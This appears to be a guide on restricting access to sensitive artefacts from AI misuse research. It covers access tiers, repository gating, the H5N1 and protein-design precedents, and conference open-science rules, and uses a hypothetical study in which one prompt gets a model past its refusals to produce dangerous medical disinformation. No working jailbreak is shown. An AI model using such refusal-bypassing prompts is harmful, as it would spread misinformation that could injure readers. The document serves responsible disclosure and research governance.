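The chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients has a chance *p* of letting a copy escape, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one recipient leaks the texts, is 1%, an invented figure. With ten recipients, the chance of a leak is about 10%. With 50 it is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. A team that expects hundreds of requests should assume that the texts will eventually become public, even if nearly everyone who signs is honest and careful.

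The ban on re-sharing is still worth having. A conscientious researcher might otherwise post the articles online next to the analysis code, as many journals and colleagues would encourage. Under the ban, that researcher will normally send people to the original team, which then knows who has the texts and can tell them about a mistake or ask them to delete an article that names a real person. The team can also give each recipient the texts in a different order and record the order, so it may be able to trace a leaked copy unless someone has shuffled the texts.

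The ban on re-sharing can't stop a dishonest recipient or recover a leaked copy. This weakness is tolerable for ordinary false news articles because they are so cheap to generate. If a single leaked copy could do serious harm, the team shouldn't send out the texts under any agreement. It can instead run other researchers' analysis code on its own computers and return only the results.

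## Deciding who gets access and running the process

Running other researchers' code on the team's own computers prevents most leaks, but it is slow for everyone, and most of what a misuse study produces doesn't need that much protection. The team can choose a level of access for each item. It then has to decide who qualifies and respond to requests.

### Five tiers of access

| Tier | How it works |
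|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone can take a copy, and the team doesn't know who has one |
| Automatic acceptance | A visitor gives a name and email address, accepts the terms and gets the files at once |
| Manual approval | A person reads each application and decides |
| Analysis on the holder's system | A researcher sends in code, and the team runs it and returns the results |
| No access | Nobody outside the team sees the material |

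Accepting requests automatically keeps almost nobody out, because someone planning misuse can give a false name. But visitors do see a warning, and the team has addresses to write to if it finds a mistake. If the team instead runs outsiders' code on its own system, the outsiders have to trust it to run the code honestly. The team also has to check the output before sending it back, since a program could print the articles.

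Biosecurity specialists have proposed similar schemes. For example, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiered access to AI tools used in biology.

The carrot-juice study could use all five tiers.

| Artefact | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | Open download | Anyone could think of them |
| Analysis code, and ratings listed by article number | Open download | Readers can check the counts without seeing any articles |
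| Comparison articles about carrots that glow in the dark | Automatic acceptance | They are false but harmless, and visitors should see the warning |
| Articles about insulin, with doctors' names removed | Manual approval | Detector builders need them, but a reposted copy could injure someone |
| Generation code, without the riskiest prompt | Manual approval | It would help a less skilled misuser make articles in bulk |
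| Unedited articles that name real doctors | Analysis on the team's system | A researcher may need to count invented quotations but doesn't need a copy |
| The prompt that defeats the fourth model's refusals | Analysis on the team's system | Outsiders can learn how well it works without reading it |
| Working prompts that volunteers wrote when testing whether the paper revealed the method | No access | They are as risky as the team's own prompt, and the study's main results don't depend on them |

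A research team that withholds a prompt can still answer questions about it. An outsider could ask the team to run the prompt on a newer model and report the number of refusals. This is weaker than independent replication, but it takes very little work.

### How often authors supply data on request

Manual approval is useful only if somebody answers the requests. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues tested whether researchers do, using papers that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019. They examined more than 3,500 papers, according to The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022), and asked for the data wherever the authors had offered to share it on request.

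Meta-Research Center's *Promised Data Unavailable?* quotes results for 1,792 papers that offered to share their data. Requests brought a reply for 254 of them (14%) and the data for 123 (6.8%). Far more requests went unanswered than were refused. If those odds held for every request, a researcher who wrote to ten teams would have only an even chance of getting at least one dataset.

Authors who promise to publish their data openly often fail to do so, too. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* describes a more recent paper in *PLOS Medicine*, which cites a 2023 study of 7,750 biomedical papers from 2015 to 2020. Authors pledged to make all their data public in 9% of the papers and did so in 3%. They therefore kept about one pledge in three, compared with one in fifteen for data on request, although the studies are too different for a close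 comparison. One likely reason for the difference is that an author uploads a dataset once, while the paper is fresh, whereas a request can arrive years later.

Medical researchers often hold patients' records and may have good reasons not to share them. Misuse researchers can't give those reasons for withholding machine-written articles, but they can always say that an applicant seemed risky. A team that doesn't expect to have time for applications should give the job of reviewing them to someone else or choose another tier. Otherwise it may describe its texts as available when nobody can get them.

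### From application to decision

A one-page form is enough for most misuse datasets. It should cover four things:

- *Identity.* The applicant gives a name and a work address. The team confirms them through contact details it finds itself, because someone could invent the ones on the form.
- *Institution.* The applicant names the body that will sign the data-use agreement and deal with a breach. Its reputation is irrelevant.
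- *Purpose.* The applicant states the research question, which texts it requires and why public ones won't do. Someone who needs only the articles by one model should get only those.
- *Security.* The applicant explains where the texts will be, who can open them and when they will be deleted.

None of these checks reveals what a person intends. A dishonest researcher with a university post would pass them, so they mainly stop people who want to stay anonymous or won't make the effort to apply. That may be enough for false news articles, but not for a list of new poisons.

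The process could then run as follows:

1. **Day 0.** The applicant gets an automatic reply with a reference number and the date by which the team will decide.
2. **Day 5.** Two people read the application, one of whom isn't an author of the study. If something is missing, they ask for it.
3. **Day 15.** They approve the request, approve part of it, offer to run the applicant's code instead, or refuse. They give the reason in writing.
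4. **Day 45.** This is the last day for an appeal, which goes to someone who took no part in the decision.

If the team hasn't answered an application by the deadline on day 15, the application should go to the person who hears appeals. Releasing the texts automatically would be risky, and treating silence as a refusal would reward the team for ignoring applicants. The rules should also forbid the team from refusing an applicant for wanting to check or criticise the study.

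The team should log each application's date and purpose, the decision and the reason for it, and which version of the dataset it sent. Publishing yearly figures without names would let outsiders see how many applicants got the texts and how long they waited.

Doctoral students graduate and their university email addresses stop working, so the paper should give a shared address and name a successor who already has control of the files. The current contact could test this arrangement once a year by having the successor handle an application alone.

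### What Zenodo and Hugging Face provide

Heppell and colleagues keep their prompts and false claims on Zenodo, and many language-model researchers use Hugging Face. Both sites can restrict a dataset's files while keeping its description public. Zenodo runs on InvenioRDM, whose manual explains the procedure in *Request access to restricted files of a record*. Hugging Face explains its own in *Gated datasets*.

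| Feature | Zenodo | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Account holders and, if the owner allows it, guests | Account holders |
| Who decides | The owner | Nobody, unless the owner switches from automatic to manual approval |
| What the form includes | The owner's conditions | Username, email address and any questions the owner adds |
| When access ends | On a date the owner can set | When the owner removes it |
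| What record remains | The request and any comments | A downloadable list with names, email addresses, dates and decisions |

On Zenodo, approval covers every version of a dataset, including future ones, so a team should put any riskier later additions in a separate record. The owner can also send a secret link that works without an account, as *About collaboration and sharing* explains, but a recipient could forward it.

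According to *Can I gain access to a restricted record's files?*, only the owner of a Zenodo record can grant access, and Zenodo's staff won't pass on the owner's contact details. Staff won't step in if the owner disappears, so the owner should give the successor the "can manage" permission, which includes control over access. Zenodo also doesn't arrange data-use agreements. Its guidance for American grant applicants, *Element 5*, advises them to deposit only data they intend to make fully open. This seems to conflict with *Access requests*, where Zenodo gives the example of clinical data that only medical professionals may see.

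Hugging Face approves individuals rather than organisations, which doesn't suit an agreement that a university has to sign. The team can get the signature outside the platform and then add the researcher's username by hand. If the dataset belongs to a laboratory's shared account, its other members can open the dataset without applying unless the team changes a setting. The owner can remove anyone's access without notice, but this doesn't delete copies already downloaded.

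A user rejected on Hugging Face can't apply again. In the forum thread *Model access denied*, an applicant who had apparently entered a university's name incorrectly found no way to correct it. In another thread, *Gated Models*, a Stanford laboratory complained that the website had nowhere to enter a reason for a rejection. The team should therefore leave an incomplete request pending and email the applicant.

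### A gated collection of malicious prompts

In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) planned to use Hugging Face's gating to restrict access to prompts instead of outputs. They took 3,133 prompts from four public collections and had five language models sort requests for working code from requests for information. The main result is a bank of 1,554 prompts that ask for malicious software. Other researchers can use the bank to measure how often models refuse.

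Before anyone gets access, the maintainers of the four collections have 14 days to review the plan. Hugging Face then hosts the prompts, and "bona fide researchers" can request them for work on refusals, safety training or the inner workings of models. If an original author asks for prompts to be removed, Young and Moody promise to reply within five business days and delete the text within 30 days, keeping the labels and ID numbers so that others can still check their results. The labels and code are to be public.

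The notice and the takedown promise mostly protect the people who wrote the prompts. Two of the four collections had no explicit licence, so Young and Moody rely on fair use, an exception in American copyright law, to include them. A maintainer can object before the prompts spread further.

Restricting access to the bank probably prevents very little misuse, because every prompt in it was already public. Young and Moody point out that researchers can rebuild a second set of 388 prompts from its public source using the published labels. The same method would probably recover much of the main bank. A misuser would have to do some sorting, but someone who wants a model to write a virus needs only one prompt that works, and a list of 1,554 requests doesn't show which ones work.

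Because access is gated, the team knows who has the prompts and can ask them to delete their copies after a takedown. The paper sets a deadline for answering the original authors but none for answering researchers who request access, and it leaves the details of the gating policy to a separate document.

### Who gets left out

Reviewers are tempted to rely on an applicant's institution because it is easy to check. But independent researchers may have nobody to sign for them, and students may need a supervisor's permission to check a study by the supervisor's friend. A university in a poorer country may have no contracts office and may be unknown to reviewers. Applicants in all these situations could have good uses for the texts. A detector that only wealthy laboratories have tested may work badly on false medical advice in languages those laboratories don't study.

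Delays are also harder on people without connections. A professor might know someone on the dataset's team to ask, but in *Reasonable time to wait for access request approval?*, an applicant for a dataset on Hugging Face was still waiting more than two weeks after first applying, and the contact address had blocked their email. Another user replied that no third party could help.

If an applicant has no institution, two people who know their work could vouch for them, and the applicant could sign the agreement personally. The security rules should require measures anyone can take, such as encrypting a laptop, rather than an expensive certificate. When the team can't approve a copy of the dataset, it should offer to run the applicant's code on it instead. The agreement should be short enough to read without a lawyer.

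Such changes make it easier for misusers to get access, because posing as an independent researcher is easier than posing as a professor. If the material is ordinary false news, the team can accept applicants it is unsure about. If a mistake could be serious, the team should require code from every applicant, however distinguished, because this is fairer than trusting people based on where they work.

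### Handing the decision to someone else

Authors know their dataset best and can quickly tell whether it would answer an applicant's question. They also have a stake in who gets access, because an applicant may want to show that the study was wrong. Even an honest author may find a critic's application less convincing than a friend's.

A custodian is a person or organisation that holds the material and decides on requests in the authors' place. A university library could do this, but the university also has an interest in its researchers' reputation. A specialist organisation is more independent and may serve several teams, but it needs funding. In either case, the authors can advise on technical questions without having a vote.

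Zenodo stores restricted files but lets their owners decide who gets access, so it isn't a custodian in this sense. Some repositories control access more closely. Dryad, a research data repository, directs authors to them when it declines a submission, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). A team should settle the arrangement before it submits its paper, because finding a custodian under pressure can be very difficult.

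### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

The United States government tried to arrange restricted access to two papers on H5N1 bird flu that had already been submitted to journals. The virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Two groups with American funding, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam, had separately altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread between people.

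The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, reviewed the papers in autumn 2011. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and began working on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need, according to an official statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that *Nature* and *Science* were willing in principle to remove the details if the government created such a system.

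In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating, to Geneva. They read the full and shortened versions under tight security. The meeting concluded that shortening the papers was not a viable option, for several practical reasons:

- The people who needed the details worked in many countries and kinds of organisation, and nobody had a way to reach them all while keeping the details confidential.
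- National and international laws would make such a system hard to set up quickly, and health agencies needed the findings soon.
- The methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

Restricting access also posed a diplomatic problem. Under a 2011 agreement, countries that supply flu viruses are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* explains that some of these countries might have seen restricted access as a breach and become less willing to send samples. The government also had not settled basic questions, such as who would store the details, who would assess applicants, and how to punish a recipient who passed the details on. The Department of Health and Human Services eventually rejected the plan as infeasible for these two papers.

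Impracticality was only one reason the papers came out in full. Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers, and the board reviewed them again in March with new information, some of it secret. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority now thought the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also expected the findings to help people watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation.

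The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research, and its benefits to public health would take longer to arrive. The board never stated how much weight it gave each reason. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, molecular biologist Richard Ebright said the decision was ultimately practical. Most plausibly, the failure of the access plan reopened the question, and the lower estimate of the danger then made full publication acceptable to most of the board.

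All the board's members, including those who wanted to publish, still saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people, and nobody had shown that restricted access could never work. The journal *Science* supported an international system, but *Nature* announced that it would not consider cutting key details or limiting access again.

### The protein-design paper of 2025

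*Science* published a paper with such a system in October 2025. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins such as the poison ricin. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers' orders encode such proteins, but the software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. Horvitz explains in *The Paraphrase Project* that the team worked with four of these companies to test and improve the software.

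The team kept the weakness secret until the companies had improved versions in use, then entrusted its sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how access works. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

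Under the arrangement, IBBIS can later declassify material if the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. These provisions settle several questions the government had left open in 2012, including who would hold the material and who would judge applicants.

The circumstances were also easier than in 2012, when health agencies around the world might have needed the list of mutations immediately. The DNA companies had received their fixes before the protein paper appeared. People who apply to IBBIS mostly want to repeat or extend the research, and they can usually wait for a committee. No treaty on sharing virus samples stood in the way.

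Microsoft says the review ensures that only legitimate scientists get access, but no committee can guarantee that. The company gives no figures for how many people have applied, how long they waited or how many IBBIS turned away, so outsiders can't tell whether access works better in practice than the offers that Gabelica and colleagues tested.

Few teams studying disinformation could afford an endowment, and false articles about carrot juice hardly justify one. But several universities could share a custodian, and much of the IBBIS arrangement costs little to copy. Any team can put an outsider on its review panel, name a successor and state what would have to change before it opened the files to everyone.

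## Meeting conference rules on open science and ethics

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers increasingly want to see the prompts, data and code behind a result. The same reviewers also ask whether publishing the paper could hurt anyone. Authors who withhold prompts to prevent harm usually have about a page to explain why, and their paper can still be rejected for what it withholds, even if they have arranged careful access to the material.

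### USENIX Security 2026

USENIX Security is one of the four leading computer security conferences. A disinformation study can fit there because it lists protecting people from misinformation among its topics.

Every paper submitted for 2026 needed two appendices, "Ethical Considerations" and "Open Science". Each could be up to a page long and did not count towards the 13-page limit. The chairs could reject a paper without review if either appendix was missing or if the ethics appendix had the wrong title.

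Authors had to use the Open Science appendix to list every artefact reviewers needed to evaluate the paper and explain how to get each one. For the first time, they had to provide the artefacts with the paper, through anonymous links. If reviewers accepted the paper, the artefacts had to stay public.

USENIX gave three examples of acceptable reasons for withholding material: licence restrictions, harm to people in the study, and the risk that someone would use an attack before defences were in place. The last reason applies to a prompt that gets past the refusals of a company's model, but only until the company fixes the model. A downloadable model may never have a defence in place, so a team relying on this reason could withhold its prompt indefinitely.

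Reviewers decided whether a reason for withholding material was good enough. In a separate call for artefacts, USENIX warned that if reviewers rejected the reason, authors had to hand over the material or lose the paper. USENIX's short summary, *Ethics and open science policy*, leaves out the exceptions, so a team that read only the summary might think it had to share everything.

A good reason for restricting access applies only to the sensitive material. USENIX recommends putting that material in a restricted repository, for instance on Zenodo, and everything else in a public one. It doesn't accept personal websites or GitHub as repositories because they may not be permanent. If authors restrict access to harmless material, USENIX withdraws its acceptance of the paper.

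Under the USENIX rules, the carrot-juice team would have to open its harmless articles about glowing carrots to everyone, instead of requiring a name and email address. Reviewers might also object to manual approval for its generation code, since USENIX says authors should normally still publish source code.

After acceptance, authors can ask USENIX's artefact evaluators to check whether their material works and reproduces the main results, even if it will never be public. The evaluators must keep the material confidential and may not retain a copy.

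Authors normally include a stakeholder analysis in the ethics appendix. They describe the harms they reduced and the harms that remain, then explain separately why they did the research and why they chose to publish it. USENIX warns against relying on an ethics board's approval, on a procedure from an earlier paper, or on arguments chosen to support a decision already made. The warning about earlier papers applies to researchers who study misuse and justify release on request as "best practice". USENIX also reminds authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

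USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they have a strong argument for waiting. A team that contacts the developer only when it submits the paper may therefore be too late.

### What changes in 2027

USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional for its 2027 conference, but it strongly encourages authors to write one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants to save the effort for new or serious risks. A misuse study could easily involve such a risk, so its authors should write the appendix anyway.

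The Open Science appendix is still compulsory, but two changes make it easier to withhold a prompt responsibly. USENIX now asks authors to show reviewers even the artefacts they won't publish, if at all possible, and only the assigned reviewers may see them. It also lists "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding, without mentioning whether defences are in place, which suits a prompt for a downloadable model much better than the previous wording did.

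USENIX invited replication papers in 2026 but won't accept them in 2027, so a researcher who repeats a misuse study with the original prompts may have to publish the results elsewhere.

The next deadline for papers is 26 January 2027, with registration a week earlier. Authors have until 29 January to upload their artefacts, but they can't change the paper during those three extra days, so they must finish the justification for withholding a prompt by 26 January.

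### ACM CCS and IEEE S&P

ACM CCS, another of the four leading security conferences, adopted an open science policy for 2026 that requires an Open Science appendix in every paper. It accepts similar reasons for withholding material to those USENIX accepts. When authors can't share everything, it encourages partial, synthetic or redacted material that still lets reviewers judge the method. A team studying misuse could provide its prompt with the most effective sentences blacked out, or a harmless prompt with the same structure.

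CCS requires an ethics appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, and ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* tells authors to add one if they are in doubt. The *Call for Papers* for AsiaCCS 2027, a related conference, likewise requires an Open Science appendix from everyone and an ethics appendix only where concerns may arise.

IEEE S&P is less strict, in that it strongly encouraged sharing artefacts from accepted papers for 2026 but did not require it, and it has kept that policy for 2027. Its evaluators can test material whose release is delayed, such as an attack under embargo, but they won't test proprietary material that will never be public. A withheld prompt could probably qualify for testing if it has a release date, but probably not if it will stay secret permanently, which gives a team another reason to set a date.

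### NeurIPS and gated datasets

NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference with a special track for evaluations and datasets, sets the strictest limits on restricted datasets. Researchers may require approval for access to a new dataset only if the public good makes this necessary, as with sensitive medical records. The approval process must also be open to a large section of the public, give people access quickly and be guaranteed to last for many years.

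NeurIPS recommends the approach of PhysioNet, a medical data repository that gives access to anyone who learns how to handle the data and agrees to the rules. NeurIPS warns authors not to use gated access to put data behind a "Data Transfer Agreement", and it can reject a paper without review for misusing the gated-access exception.

PerDisNews would probably fail this test because of its strict conditions. A misuse team could instead offer a short online course and give access to everyone who passed. That would keep out careless visitors, but a propagandist could also pass.

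Gated access also complicates anonymous review, because reviewers who apply for a dataset reveal their identity to its authors. NeurIPS requires in its call for papers that reviewers be able to open the data without a personal request. Authors can provide a private preview link, or create an account with access and share its login details.

These rules also apply to machine-written text, and they are hardest to meet when a paper's main contribution is a tool. If a team presents its generation code as a reusable way to produce disinformation for testing detectors, it must release the code when it submits the paper. NeurIPS allows a private test set only if the public part of the dataset is the main contribution, so a team could publish its plain prompts as a benchmark and withhold a few others.

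The main NeurIPS track is easier for a team that withholds prompts. Authors must complete a checklist, but NeurIPS does not reject a paper for leaving out code unless the code is central to the contribution. It does require some reasonable way for other researchers to reproduce or verify the results. Authors can't switch tracks after submitting, so they need to compare the rules before deciding how to present the work.

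One checklist question covers safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. The guidance mentions usage rules, access restrictions and unsafe images in datasets collected from the internet, but not prompts or machine-written articles. A team studying misuse could fairly answer "not applicable", but it would do better to describe its restrictions there, because the final checklist is published with the paper.

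The NeurIPS ethics code leaves authors to resolve the same tension. In its handbook, the conference asks for enough information to reproduce the results, but also for safeguards on high-risk models and responsible disclosure of security flaws.

### ACL Rolling Review

Many papers on language technology go through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for ACL and related conferences. Authors state in a checklist whether they discussed the potential risks of their work, such as disinformation. They also report the licence or terms for their artefacts, the intended use, and any steps they took to protect people identified in the data. The suggested ways to reduce risk include gated release of a model.

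Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they explain why, and a "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. The chairs can reject a paper without review if its authors repeatedly give neither the information nor an explanation. A team that explains its decision can therefore withhold its prompts without breaking the checklist's rules. A reviewer who finds the explanation inadequate has less power to insist on seeing the prompts than a reviewer at USENIX.

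In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) tell reviewers that a dataset on a sensitive topic, such as misinformation detection, does not automatically need a full ethics review. Stronger reasons for one include work with marginalised communities and annotators having to read traumatising material. They give this advice because reviewers had been flagging many papers without justification, which wasted the ethics reviewers' time.

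The advice is reasonable for a dataset of old rumours collected to train a detector. It suits a misuse study less well, because the greatest danger may come from a working prompt rather than the subject of the texts. A reviewer who thinks a prompt could cause serious harm can still flag the paper, and should explain how the harm could occur.

| Venue | Artefacts | Ethics | A prompt that the authors withhold |
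|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Due with the paper, or explain | Compulsory appendix | Reviewers can reject the reason and require release |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Due within three days of the paper, or explain | Appendix encouraged | Authors should show it to reviewers if possible |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Available during review, or explain | Appendix if the paper raises concerns | Authors justify it and are encouraged to share a redacted version |
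| IEEE S&P 2026 | Encouraged after acceptance | Not compulsory for every paper | Evaluators can test it if release is only delayed |
| NeurIPS 2026, datasets track | New datasets due with the paper; code if it is the main contribution | Checklist | Possible if it isn't the main contribution |
| ACL Rolling Review | Authors report on what they used and created | Checklist | Authors can explain the omission |

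### Whether compulsory ethics sections help

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examines how the four leading security conferences came to regulate ethics. It draws on 99 calls for papers and on interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers, which lasted 71 minutes on average. The first mention of ethics in these calls was a single sentence from USENIX in 2013. By 2024, 22.3% of papers at the four conferences contained terms related to ethics, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX.

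In 2025, USENIX became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. Hantke and colleagues report that over 20% of submissions were rejected in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked this section. They presumably mean rejection before review, since leading conferences normally reject far more than 20% of submissions. If so, many papers were rejected over a formality, whether or not the research was ethical.

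Several interviewees feared that strict enforcement would produce mere compliance. One compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to choose weaker passwords and reuse them. There were already signs of this. Two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A former programme chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement.

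There is still a good case for requiring all authors to write something about ethics. According to one interviewee, the worst ethical problems appear in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". Those authors would find an optional section easiest to skip. The audit of 54 papers on hacking agents supports this point, since 23 of them did not acknowledge that attackers could also use the agents. The requirement is also a small burden on authors, because the section has its own page.

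More than half of the interviewees said that writing about ethics helped them reflect on their research, and one had thought about ethics more for USENIX 2025 than for any other conference. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping ethics sections compulsory, with clear exceptions and perhaps a short checklist. USENIX has instead made its appendix optional for 2027.

The interviews can't show how common these opinions are or whether any study became safer. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, as the researchers acknowledge. The Open Science appendix may do more good than a general ethics section when prompts are withheld, because authors have to name what is missing and reviewers can check the reason. A language model can write a page about balancing risks and benefits, but someone has to measure a success rate before a paper can report it.

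Conference review comes too late to protect people from a harmful experiment, but it can still prevent third-party misuse because reviewers see the paper before the conference publishes it. However, USENIX allows preprints during review, and if the team has already posted its prompts with one, reviewers can no longer keep them from being misused.

Earlier advice would be better, and some researchers have asked for it. Two senior interviewees recalled a service for ethics questions that closed because few people used it. Ethics committees mostly see papers that an ordinary reviewer has flagged, and a reviewer interested only in the technical result may miss a problem. The conferences can also disagree. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted.

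### Making weaker claims when readers can't check them

Conferences could also let authors withhold material but limit what those authors can claim. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose this for papers that conclude a powerful model is safe enough. One of their examples is a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, made without releasing the prompts. They argue that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check.

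Under their proposal, authors would list each safety claim, the artefacts needed to evaluate it and the level of access they want:

- With public artefacts, the authors could make the claim in full.
- If release would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the artefacts. The authors could then make a strong but qualified claim.
- If even confidential review were impossible, the authors could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

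The panel could also decide that supposedly sensitive artefacts were safe to publish. The main practical difficulty is finding enough qualified people to serve on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a network of organisations that could host secure reviews, but one of Hantke's interviewees said conferences already struggle to find enough ordinary reviewers.

A misuse study usually reports that a model is unsafe, so many such studies would fall outside the proposal, but its principle is still useful. If the carrot-juice team withholds the prompt that gets past the fourth model's refusals, it can still report that the model wrote 100 dangerous articles, which readers can examine. Before claiming that one phrase in the prompt caused the model to comply, the team should have an outsider run the prompt with and without that phrase. Otherwise, it should present the explanation as a guess.

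### A justification that reviewers can check

The carrot-juice team could write the following statement for its Open Science appendix. All the figures are invented.

> The plain prompts, saved refusals, ratings, analysis code and comparison articles about glowing carrots are at [anonymous link], along with the generation code without the withheld prompt. The 400 articles about insulin, with doctors' names removed, are in a restricted repository because a reposted copy could persuade someone to stop taking insulin. Reviewers can open these articles with the login below. We withhold one prompt from the public. The fourth model refused all 100 plain requests but complied with 100 of 125 requests that used this prompt. Our raters found 70 of its articles convincing, compared with at most 35 out of 100 from any other model. Ten volunteers tried to write an equivalent prompt from this paper, and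 two succeeded within four hours. The developer has had the prompt for 60 days and has not fixed the weakness. Without the prompt, readers can count the refusals and rate the articles again, but they cannot replicate the fourth model's results exactly. Reviewers may read and run the prompt, and we have published its hash. We will release it 18 months after publication unless it still makes a widely used model much more likely to give dangerous medical advice than a plain request does.

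The statement is specific enough for a reviewer to dispute. The other three models already write such articles on request, so the case for secrecy depends on the fourth model's articles being more convincing. A reviewer should ask whether the two raters knew which model had written each article, and whether they agreed with each other. If the difference disappears when new raters score the articles, the prompt would give a misuser very little help in writing them, and the team should probably release it.

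The reviewer should also ask how experienced the volunteers were. If they had never tried to get around a model's refusals before, their failures are weak evidence about what a more experienced misuser could do. Even with suitable volunteers, two successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The reviewer should run the prompt a few times and ask who will decide in 18 months whether to release it.

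A weaker statement might look like this:

> We cannot share the prompts and code because of ethical concerns. The dataset is available from us on reasonable request. Our institution's ethics board approved the study, and releasing the work this way follows best practice in the field.

Every sentence could be true, and the authors may have good reasons they haven't given. A reviewer should ask for those reasons before recommending rejection.

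| What the authors wrote | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|
| "Ethical concerns" | Who could use the prompts to cause harm, and what could they do that they can't do already? |
| "The prompts and code" | Does every prompt carry this risk? What harm could the analysis code do? |
| "On reasonable request" | Who decides, on what terms and by when? Who will answer after the authors change jobs? |
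| "Ethics board approved the study" | Did the board consider the release plan, or only the treatment of the raters? |
| "Best practice" | Why does it suit this study? |

The reviewer should also ask to see the prompts in confidence. If the authors refuse, they should explain why they can't share the prompts with a reviewer who is bound to secrecy, and make weaker claims about any result that depends on those prompts.

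Before submitting, a team should decide what it will do if reviewers reject its reasons for withholding material. A doctoral student who needs the publication may be tempted to release a dangerous prompt to save the paper. At USENIX in 2026, authors could no longer withdraw a paper once the response period had begun. USENIX invites authors who have doubts about sharing their artefacts to contact the chairs before submitting. If the chairs won't accept the restriction and the team still considers it necessary, the team can submit the paper elsewhere.
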